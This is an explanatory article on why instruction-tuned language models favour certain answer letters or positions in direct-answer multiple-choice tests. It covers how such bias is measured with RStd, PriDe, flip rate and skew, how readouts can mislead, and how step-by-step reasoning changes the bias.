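# Why instruction-tuned language models favour certain answer letters when they answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning

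## What does it mean for a model to favour an answer letter?

Large language models, which are programs that predict text, are often tested by giving them a multiple-choice question and asking for the letter of the right answer. Many models return some letters more often than the content of the options justifies. This is a letter bias, a preference for an option label (the symbol that names an option, usually A, B, C or D) regardless of which option it names or where it appears in the list. "Preference" here means only a statistical tendency in the answers. Researchers also use the terms selection bias, label bias and token bias, though not always for exactly the same thing.

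Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, documented the effect in 20 models. They drew samples of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, with 250 right answers under each letter. A model with no preference among the letters would therefore choose each one about 25% of the time. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for 15.8%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo chose C for 32.3% and A for 22.5%.

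Preferences of this size matter because researchers often have only a single letter to judge by. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, LLaMA-30B's score on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. That put it above GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 65.3% on the same arrangement and had led by 14 points in the original order. Newer models have the problem too. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found that rotating the options changed which of two models scored higher in about 15% of comparisons on benchmarks with more than two options.

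Position bias also affects surveys of what models "prefer". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers attitudes to risk from models' choices and fits an extra position-bias term for each model. Without reasoning, the estimates of this term range from 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.72 for Gemma 2 9B. Developers also use models as judges to decide which of two responses is better, and swapping the order of the responses alone can reverse the verdict (He, Zheng and Han, *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026).

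### From the question to the letter

In one example, Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model from Microsoft, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat (A), light (B), solar (C) and electrical (D), and the prompt ended with "Answer:".

The tokenizer, a fixed procedure, first cuts this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which picks out chunks of text by how often they occur. The vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A capital A is normally a token of its own.

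The tokens then pass through several dozen layers. At each layer the network computes an internal state for every position in the prompt, and each state can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). In the radiator prompt that position is the colon. Everything the network has computed about radiators and the four options can affect the answer only through this state.

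The model uses it to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of token *i* is therefore exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If one letter's logit is 0.2 higher than another's, their combined probability is split 55 to 45, and if it is 3 higher, the split is 95 to 5.

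The program that runs the model then chooses a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after sharpening or flattening them with a setting called temperature. Studies of letter bias mostly avoid random draws because they would add noise to the measured effect.

Phi-3-mini correctly answered A, which was heat. Ok and colleagues then rotated the options, moving heat to B, then C, then D, and the model still answered A each time. Heat received 0.44 of the probability on the four letters at B, 0.44 at C and 0.32 at D, while the option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. If they had tested only the original order, the model would have appeared to know what radiators do.

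All of this happened in direct-answer mode, in which the model must answer without writing any reasoning first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, between "direct answer" prompts and prompts that ask the model to think step by step. A model that thinks step by step chooses its letter based on the prompt and the reasoning it has just written, while a model in direct-answer mode chooses in a single prediction from the prompt alone.

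Researchers collect direct answers in two ways, which can give different results. One is the first-token readout, in which they compare the next-token probabilities of the option labels and take the most probable label as the answer, even if another token, such as the opening word of a sentence, is more probable. The other is to let the model write and see which letter its text opens with. Ok and colleagues used the first-token readout for their main results and checked them against generated answers.

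### Content, letter and place

A simple additive model makes the idea of a letter preference exact. Each option gets a score with three parts:

score of an option = content score + letter offset + place offset

The content score reflects how well the option answers the question. The letter offset depends only on the option's label, wherever that label appears in the list, and the place offset depends only on whether the option is listed first, second, third or fourth. The model answers with the label of the highest-scoring option.

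The formula goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who treated the observed probability of a label as a prior for that label multiplied by the probability the model would give the option's content without that prior, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. They combined letter and place in one prior because B always comes second in an ordinary list. Separate offsets matter for explaining where the bias comes from, since a preference for the symbol A and a preference for whatever comes first could have quite different causes. The radiator example does not distinguish between the two.

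Suppose that A has a letter offset of 0.5, all other offsets are zero, and only A and B are likely answers. B is correct and leads on content by 0.3. A then scores 0.5 against B's 0.3, so the model answers A, which gets 55% of the probability shared by the two letters. Without the offset, A would get 43% and the model would answer B. If B instead leads on content by 3, the offset raises A's share from 5% to 8% but the model still answers B, because an offset of 0.5 can overturn only leads smaller than 0.5.

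The offset can also favour the correct option. If that option had been at A with a lead of 0.3, the offset would have widened the lead to 0.8, and the model would have looked more certain than its knowledge justified. In signal detection theory, which Laubrock applies to language models, such an offset shifts the criterion (the readiness to give one answer rather than another) by the same amount for every question, without changing sensitivity (the ability to tell a right option from a wrong one).

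The bias should therefore show mainly on questions where the model is uncertain, and it does. Ok and colleagues compared questions where the model's answer changed when the options were rotated with questions where it stayed the same. For a typical model and benchmark, if we pick one question at random from each group, the one whose answer changed has the smaller gap between the model's two leading options about 85% of the time. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models used as judges also show the strongest position bias when the two responses are close in quality.

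A larger offset can override a larger lead on content, and the radiator question shows that the offset can be large. With "electrical" at A and "heat" at B, "electrical" led by about 0.24 logits. After one rotation, "electrical" was at B and "heat" at C, and "electrical" had at most about 0.01 of the probability, which puts it nearly 4 logits behind. The content was identical in both prompts, so if B and C carry similar offsets, the combined letter and place offset for A must have been around 4 logits or more, enough to override a clear lead on content.

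The additive model is an approximation, and a letter offset is best understood as an average over many questions. If each letter had the same offset on every question, subtracting it would make the answers agree across orderings. Ok and colleagues estimated the offsets on 5% of the questions and subtracted them on the rest. Almost as many answers changed with the order as before, though the ones that changed leaned much less towards the favoured letters. The estimates may have been imprecise, the offsets may vary from question to question, or the content score may shift when the options move. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

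### Where an offset could come from

Letter offsets must arise while a model is being built, since nobody writes them in by hand. An instruction-tuned model is built in several stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and other text through the network, which predicts each next token in turn. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns higher probability to the actual next tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

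Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example prompts, each paired with an answer to imitate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says SFT teaches the model "to produce answers in the right shape". For a multiple-choice question, that may well be just the answer letter.

Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two responses is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the older method step by step. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to favour chosen responses over rejected ones without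 a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation or the letter in an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes it as the newest type of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining.

Not all developers follow this order. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning before DPO, and *What Broke & Why* reports that developers of models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning. If a letter preference depended on one stage, models that skipped that stage should not have it.

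Model families (the models a developer releases under one name, usually in several sizes), such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, differ in which letter they favour and how strongly, even though they are built in broadly the same way. Nobody has traced why. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern across LLaMA models of different sizes trained on the same data, which fits poorly with the explanation that some letter is more often the right answer in the training data. They could only speculate that the preference comes from an interaction between the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings.

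The design of the network is a weaker candidate for the letter offset. He and colleagues trace a pull towards the beginning of a text to the rule that each position can draw only on earlier ones, but that rule concerns place, and it holds in nearly all current language models, so it cannot by itself explain why families differ. Four other candidates remain:

- Pretraining text may simply contain some labels more often than others; *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that "A" might be commoner in English than "D".
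- The tokenizer may treat the labels unequally, for instance if the token for a letter after a space also serves as an ordinary word, as "A" does and "D" does not.
- Preference tuning may pass on a lean from the people or models that judged the responses, or amplify a small one that the model already had.
- Other post-training data, from supervised examples to the answer keys behind correctness rewards, may have right answers bunched under certain letters, which is a real possibility where models wrote the questions, since *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most models tend to put the correct answer at A when they write mathematics questions.

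## How can a letter preference be measured and separated from a position preference?

The simplest measurement is to count how often a model chooses each letter. Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, did this for a system that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. Over 50 multiple-choice questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, it chose D almost twice as often as it should have. But D was also the last option in every list, so the count can't separate a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last position.

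The count may also exaggerate the bias, because the answer key itself held more Ds than an even spread would give. Chauhan asked each question again with the option texts reversed and then rotated, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, yet the system still answered D 20 times. Only four of the 50 answers were wrong, so at least 16 of those 20 Ds must have been right.

### Taking the answer key out of the measurement

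Zheng and colleagues deal with uneven keys by using recalls instead of counts. The recall of a letter is the share of questions with the right answer at that letter that the model gets right. Extra Ds in the key do not in themselves raise the recall of D. The measure they propose, RStd, is the standard deviation of the recalls:

RStd = √{[(*r*_A − *r̄*)² + (*r*_B − *r̄*)² + (*r*_C − *r̄*)² + (*r*_D − *r̄*)²] / 4}

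where *r̄* is the mean of the four recalls. A model with no preference has roughly equal recalls and an RStd near zero. LLaMA-30B, which scored 68.2% with every right answer at A, scored 54.1%, 50.1% and 41.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved the answers to B, C and D. That gives an RStd of 9.7 percentage points. The same test gives GPT-3.5-turbo an RStd of 4.8.

RStd does not separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because A is still the first option and D the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* reports a similar test, in which some models avoided D, and acknowledges that the method cannot separate the two biases.

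Rotating all the options, as in the radiator example, removes the effect of content more thoroughly because each text appears once under every letter. In the additive model, each letter then receives the same total content score, so any remaining difference between letters comes from the offsets. But each letter stays in the same position, so rotation measures only the sum of the letter and position offsets.

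### Moving the letters away from their places

To separate the offsets, researchers have to break the link between letter and position. Zheng and colleagues did this by shuffling the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Over many such lists, every letter appears in every position. The recalls of the letters therefore even out if a model favours only certain positions, since each letter benefits equally, but stay uneven if it favours only certain letters.

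GPT-3.5-turbo's recall still varied between answer letters after the labels were shuffled. Its RStd, which measures this variation, was 5.5 on MMLU with the ordinary labels and 5.1 with shuffled ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it went from 3.3 to 3.7. When the researchers removed the labels and had the model write out the option it chose, RStd fell to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC. They concluded that a preference for the label tokens was a primary cause of the bias, and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

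This argument has two difficulties. First, a list labelled B, D, A, C is unusual, and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9% when the model was given such lists. Second, removing the labels changes the task, because the model must produce a whole option instead of one letter. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length, and accuracy usually fell. Some of the drop in bias could come from this new way of determining the model's answer.

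Removing the labels also had mixed effects in other models. The bias almost vanished in LLaMA-13B but remained pronounced in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B it rose slightly on MMLU and ARC, which would make sense if the letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other when the options were labelled.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models, moving each option together with its label. The change in RStd varied so much across models that they judged the test inconclusive. They then replaced A to D with rare symbols such as §, which have no familiar order, and shuffled either the symbols or the option texts. Every model still favoured some options, and the bias in each model changed unpredictably.

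This second experiment used only about 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects. With 75 questions per symbol and 40% accuracy, chance alone produces an RStd of 4 or 5 points, so some of the unpredictability may be noise. A larger test by Alzahrani and colleagues avoids this problem by using all 14,042 MMLU questions. It kept the symbols in a fixed order, and most models showed more bias with the unfamiliar symbols than with A to D. We would not expect this from a preference for common English letters, but a position preference could explain it.

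Whether the letter or the position matters more can also vary by subject within one model. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) reports how often Llama 2 7B changed its answer when the researchers varied the labels or the order of the options. On abstract algebra, changing the labels altered 59% of the answers and changing the order altered 26%. On conceptual physics, the figures were 50% and 80%. These rates measure how often the answers changed, but not which letters or positions the model favoured.

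Zheng and colleagues' conclusion does not carry over to every model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the answer options from legal questions. The model chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Across the study's items, the bias depended mainly on position and only secondarily on the label tokens.

The legal study also checks whether a model uses the options' content at all. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy when the right answer is in a given position equals the rate at which it chooses that position, so its accuracies for the four positions must add up to one. Sonnet 4.6's added up to 1.427, so it was using some information from the option texts despite its strong preference for the end of the list.

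Letter and position preferences may also interact. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that models writing their own questions put the right answer first more often when the options had no labels. If the same happens when models answer questions, removing the labels would change the position preference as well as eliminate the letter preference.

### Questions with no better option

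Another approach is to make the options equally good, so that even a small preference for a label or position can decide the answer. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes choices among options labelled ZK, MP, RV and QT, where the prompt states that the labels mean nothing. One model version favoured a particular label wherever it appeared, while another favoured a particular position whatever its label. Grok 3, from xAI, always chose the first option, so counting the labels it chose would only have shown which label the researchers had put first most often.

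The study measures the strength of a preference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares and an even split. With four options, the distance ranges from 0, when each option gets a quarter of the choices, to 0.75, when one option gets them all.

*Maya a1* (2026) uses the same measure in an even stricter test. Every option has an identical description, and letters are assigned to positions at random, so the letter and position preferences can be estimated separately. For one version of the model, the position preference was 0.060 and the letter preference 0.064 at one list length, and 0.216 and 0.125 at another. Maya a1 is a decision model that does not generate text token by token, so these figures provide little evidence about chatbots, but the design would work for them as well.

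In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built NonsenseQA, a benchmark of 1,000 meaningless questions. Each question has 5 to 20 random words, each option has one to six, and the answer marked correct is random. A model with no other information should score 25%. In the usual format, with lettered options, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some reached medians above 95%.

Those scores measure more than letter bias. The prompts included five solved examples, and when the researchers moved the right answer to a given position, they moved it in the examples too, so a model could score well by copying the pattern. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, median accuracy fell by 12.5 to 52 percentage points, depending on the model. That fall combines the effects of removing the letters, changing the answer format and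 weakening the pattern in the examples. Running NonsenseQA without examples, and shuffling which letter labels each position, would give a cleaner estimate of letter bias.

Even that estimate would rest on the assumption that a model has the same offsets on nonsense as on real questions. Ok and colleagues point to earlier work on text classification in which corrections based on content-free inputs sometimes did harm.

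### Estimating the letter prior from real questions

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates the letter prior from ordinary questions. Suppose a question has two options, "copper" and "wood". When copper is option A, the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. When copper is option B, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, so it answers A in both orders.

PriDe takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across the two orders. For A this is √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69, and for B it is √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28. Rescaling these values to sum to one gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior and rescaling again gives copper 0.62 in both orders. The model therefore favours copper, but its preference for A is stronger, so it picks the other answer when copper is B.

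The general formula, for a question *q* asked in *n* rotations, is

prior(letter | *q*) ∝ exp[(1/*n*) Σ log P(letter | *q*, rotation)]

Each option text appears once under every letter, so the logarithms of the content terms have the same sum for each letter and cancel when the result is rescaled. This works only if the content terms do not depend on the order of the options, which the method assumes.

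Asking every question in every rotation takes a lot of compute, so PriDe does this for a small sample, averages the priors and applies the average to the remaining questions. Zheng and colleagues found that the estimate was stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, and that it transferred reasonably well from one subject to another. The letters stay in the same positions throughout, so PriDe's prior for A combines any preference for the letter A with any preference for the first option.

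### Flip rate and positional skew

A bias score can be high because many answers change with the order of the options, or because the few that change all go to the same letter. Ok and colleagues separate the two exactly by asking each question once in every rotation of the options. They count a question as flipped if the model does not choose the same option text every time. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to the flipped questions.

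Here is an invented example with four questions and four rotations:

| Question | Times A | Times B | Times C | Times D | Flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| All | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 4 |

On each of questions 1 and 2, the model always chooses the same option text. That text appears once under each letter, so the answers are spread evenly across the letters. On question 3, the model always answers A, so it chooses a different text each time. Only questions 3 and 4 can make the letter totals uneven.

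Over all 16 answers, the shares of the letters are 50%, 19%, 19% and 12%. Their standard deviation, which Ok and colleagues call the pooled standard deviation, is 0.147. Among the eight answers to the flipping questions, the shares are 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 0%, with a standard deviation of 0.293. Multiplying 0.293 by the flip rate of one half gives the pooled standard deviation.

This is always true under full rotation. Let *f* be a letter's share of all answers, *g* its share of the answers to flipping questions, *F* the flip rate and *K* the number of letters. Questions that do not flip contribute an even 1/*K* to every letter, so

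*f* = (1 − *F*)/*K* + *F* × *g*

and therefore *f* − 1/*K* = *F* × (*g* − 1/*K*). Every letter's deviation from an even share is *F* times its deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

pooled standard deviation = flip rate × positional skew

Another model could produce the same totals of 8, 3, 3 and 2 by flipping on all four questions and answering A twice on each. Its flip rate would be 1 and its skew only 0.147. A pooled score would be the same for both models, although one has a strong lean on a few questions and the other has a mild lean on all of them. RStd has the same weakness because, under full rotation, it equals the flip rate times the spread, across the letters, of the model's accuracy on the flipping questions.

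Ok and colleagues calculated both factors across their 41 models and 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 (−1 would mean it fell without exception). This is partly arithmetic, because a question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer, and an accurate model gives few wrong answers. But this arithmetic doesn't limit the flip rate on four-option benchmarks where a model scored 75% or less, and the correlation there was still −0.88. The skew was only loosely related to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.33.

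The skew followed the letter prior. The researchers compared the PriDe prior with the skew in answers to flipping questions they had not used to estimate it. On four-option benchmarks the two had a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they favour the same letters in the same proportions and 0 means they are unrelated. The median was −0.10 when the prior's letters were scrambled. Dividing out the real prior reduced the skew by about 36%, while dividing out the scrambled one increased it by about 34%.

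The skew is more informative than the flip rate about the origin of letter bias, because it shows which letters a model favours when it is uncertain. A high flip rate mostly shows that the model is uncertain. Ok and colleagues used plain rotation, in which A always comes first, so their skew, like the PriDe prior, combines letter and position preferences. Neither result shows that the letters themselves are responsible.

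If a model can give different answers to the same prompt, researchers measuring its flip rate also need to repeat the prompt with the options in the same order. Ok and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed 21.0% of its answers between two orders of the options, but also changed 16.8% when the order stayed the same. Without the repeat, the full 21.0% could have been mistaken for an effect of the order.

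### When the readout and the written answer disagree

All these measures depend on knowing which option the model chose, and the first-token readout can differ from the answer a chat model writes. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, the readout disagreed with the written answer on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat. On opinion questions, disagreement reached 66.2%, partly because the models refused to answer.

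The readout can create a letter preference. When the prompt contained a sample question ending "Answer: C", the first-token readout for Llama 2 70B Chat gave C about 85% of the time, while the answers the model wrote were spread more evenly across the letters. When the prompt had no sample and instead told the model to start with a letter, the readout gave C 32.1% of the time.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured RStd for both first-token and written answers. The written answers were less biased in Gemma 7B and in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but not in Mistral 7B, which nearly always began with the letter as asked. In the two models where the first-token and written answers disagreed on more than half the questions, the written answers were less biased even when the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a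 space, so the first token came before the letter. Using a later token helped, but the written answers were still more robust.

The readout can also record an ordinary word as an answer letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the readout records as A although the model chose C. This error could inflate the measured preference for A, because A is the only one of the four letters that is also a common first word in English sentences.

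A readout can also be wrong if it misses letters joined to brackets. Llama often answers "(B)", and its tokenizer has single tokens that combine the opening bracket with the letter. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), a readout that ignored these tokens disagreed with the written answer on 6.9% of prompts for the original model and on 19.7% after one kind of further training. This mismatch produced a spurious training effect. A study comparing letter bias before and after fine-tuning could make the same error if training changes how the model formats its answers.

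One safeguard is to check the total probability of the permitted answers. In an extreme case from *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question but asked the model to choose a forecast from five numbers. Qwen3-4B gave almost all the probability to the letter A and only about five parts in a trillion to the five numbers combined. Rescaling those five probabilities to sum to one would still have produced a normal-looking forecast.

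The readout is not always misleading, however. When Guo and colleagues had three Qwen3 models answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, the most probable letter matched the written answer whenever their program could find one. Ok and colleagues repeated their analysis with answers the models wrote directly. On the models and benchmarks they could compare, the correlation between skew and accuracy was −0.46 for written answers and −0.40 for the first-token readout, so at least this pattern does not depend on reading the first token.

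## How strong is the preference in direct answers, and does reasoning remove it?

In recent measurements, models mostly favour options at the start of the list or avoid those at the end. Li and colleagues asked each MMLU question with the correct answer at A, then at B, C and D, and models generally did best when it was at A. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, gave four commercial models MMLU questions from five subjects, with the answer options in every possible order. The detectable biases were a steady decline from A to D in the weaker models and a drop at D alone in others. The models that avoided D in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* fit the same pattern.

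There are exceptions. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, has five options per question, so an even spread would give each one 20%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the second option 25.5% of the time and the first 16.9%. DeepSeek V3 chose the last option less often than the others, and GPT-4o showed little or no bias. The study of legal questions found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the last option.

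Most of these results don't distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because A always came first. *MORABLES* partly separates the two by replacing the letters with numbers. Llama 3.3's pattern stayed the same, so the model does not simply favour the symbol B. But "2" is also the second label, so the model could favour either the second position or the second label.

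Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, removed the answer labels for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and measured how far its choices on MMLU were from an even spread. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the spread is even, fell from 0.0191 with labels to 0.0101 without them, while accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the labels caused part of the bias, though an uneven answer key could also account for some of what remained. When Jeong and colleagues put the correct answers only in positions the model rarely chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

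A low score at D can have causes other than bias. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had models rate each option from 0 to 100 on its own, so the models could not favour a position in a list. GPT-4.1 mini still got only 77.4% of questions right when the correct answer had originally been at D. This was partly because of options such as "all of the above", which make no sense in isolation. Such an option was correct in 41 questions, and in 37 of those it was at D. Without these questions, the figure for D rose to 82.6%.

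### Size, accuracy and number of options

Li and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models answered either directly or step by step, with either zero or five solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy when the correct answer was placed at A, B, C or D.

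| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
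| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model has the largest gap in direct answers, which fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. Above that size, the trend is weak. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of DeepSeek-V3.2, a model less than half its size.

A model's accuracy may affect the strength of its letter preference more than its size does. Hanna and Feng measured direct answers from four models on MMLU and on science questions from ARC-Challenge. They rotated the options, so RStd, the spread in accuracy across the letters, combines the effects of an option's letter and its position.

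| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.3 |

Llama looks far more biased than Qwen on both benchmarks, but it is also less accurate on both. Llama on ARC and Qwen on MMLU have similar accuracy, and their flip rates and RStd are almost identical. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, but much of the apparent difference between the two families could come from Llama being unsure more often.

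Models with similar accuracy can still differ in how strongly they favour certain letters. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar accuracies and flip rates, yet GPT-4.1 mini's RStd is about five times as high. Both models often change their answers when the options are reordered, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy depends much more on which letter is correct.

The effect of the number of options also depends on the model. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images, dividing each model's accuracy in its worst position by its accuracy in its best, so 1 means no bias. Two small InternVL models scored at least 0.85 with two options, but as low as 0.56 with three or four. Qwen models scored 0.85 or above throughout, while LLaVA models always favoured the first position and scored between 0.33 and 0.67 overall. These figures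 measure position bias, with no separate estimate for labels.

### Solved examples can create a preference

Given five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.9 points lower when the correct answer moved from A to B, the largest gap Li and colleagues found. Without the examples, its largest gap was 15.3 points. The examples came from FLAN, an earlier instruction-tuning project, and Li and colleagues suggest that such examples can introduce bias if their correct answers are unevenly spread over the letters. Nowak and colleagues found that models pick up this kind of pattern even when the questions are meaningless.

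The effect of solved examples varies between models of similar size. The same five examples widened the gap for Qwen3-30B from 8.6 to 19.8 points but narrowed it for Qwen3-32B from 7.8 to 3.4. A bias measured with examples in the prompt is therefore a poor guide to the bias a model learned in training. This problem also affects the pedagogy benchmark, whose prompts contained three solved examples. At least one of the four letters was never a correct answer in those examples, which may have contributed to some models' avoidance of D.

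### Why accurate models look unbiased

Tamba could detect a bias only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The upper limit has a simple arithmetic basis, which Ok and colleagues set out. Suppose we ask *N* questions in each of *K* rotations. A model with accuracy *A* then gives *NK*(1 − *A*) wrong answers. Every flipped question includes at least one of them, so the flip rate *F* cannot exceed the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions:

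*F* ≤ *K*(1 − *A*)

With four options, at most 20% of the questions can flip at 95% accuracy, and at most 8% at 98% accuracy. Questions that don't flip are always right or always wrong, so the accuracies in any two rotations can't differ by more than the flip rate. A model with 98% accuracy therefore can't have a gap of more than 8 points between rotations, however strongly it favours A when it is unsure.

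A pooled score can also hide a strong preference. Ok and colleagues found nearly the same pooled standard deviation for Qwen2.5-72B on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, and Llama 3.2 3B on LogiQA, a test of logic. The two results came from opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

Tamba notes that every frontier model scores above the detectable range on standard MMLU, and concludes that a missing signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased". The range's lower limit of 60% accuracy looks less general, because LLaMA-30B showed a gap of 27 points in tests by Zheng and colleagues with an accuracy of about 53%. Tamba's 24,000 calls cover only 250 questions per model, each in all 24 answer orders, so the lower limit may depend on the sample and the statistical test.

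### What changes when the model reasons first

Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap for most models. The average across the eight models in their table fell from about 8 points to 3.5, but GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. GPT-5.2's gap was 8.1 points when the prompt included five solved examples with reasoning, compared with 2.2 when it answered directly with examples.

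The improvement was also much less reliable outside English. With step-by-step prompts, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Some models have a built-in thinking mode, in which they write long reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues describe these models as nearly immune to position bias. They tested the mode on multiple-choice questions in two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias when it reasoned without the mode.

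Hanna and Feng's results show that reasoning can remove most of a model's preference for particular letters without making its answers stable. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, its RStd on MMLU fell from 5.6 to 0.8, but it still changed its answer on 53.3% of questions when the options were reordered, compared with 54.7% without reasoning. Dividing RStd by this flip rate shows that the spread in accuracy on the flipped questions fell from about 10 points to 1.5, so the changes hardly favoured particular letters. Some of the changes may have had little to do with the order, since a small change in the prompt can lead to different reasoning.

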